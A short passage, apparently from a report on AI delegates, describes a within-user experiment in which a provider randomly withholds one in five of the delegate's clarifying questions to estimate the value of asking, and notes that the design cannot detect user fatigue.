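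A smaller provider could randomise questions instead of users. The delegate would randomly withhold one in five of the questions it had decided to ask, and the provider would compare later decisions that depended on the missing answers with decisions where the delegate had asked. This gives a direct estimate of the value of asking, and each user contributes several comparisons. The trial can't show whether a policy exhausts users over time, because they all receive nearly the same number of questions.
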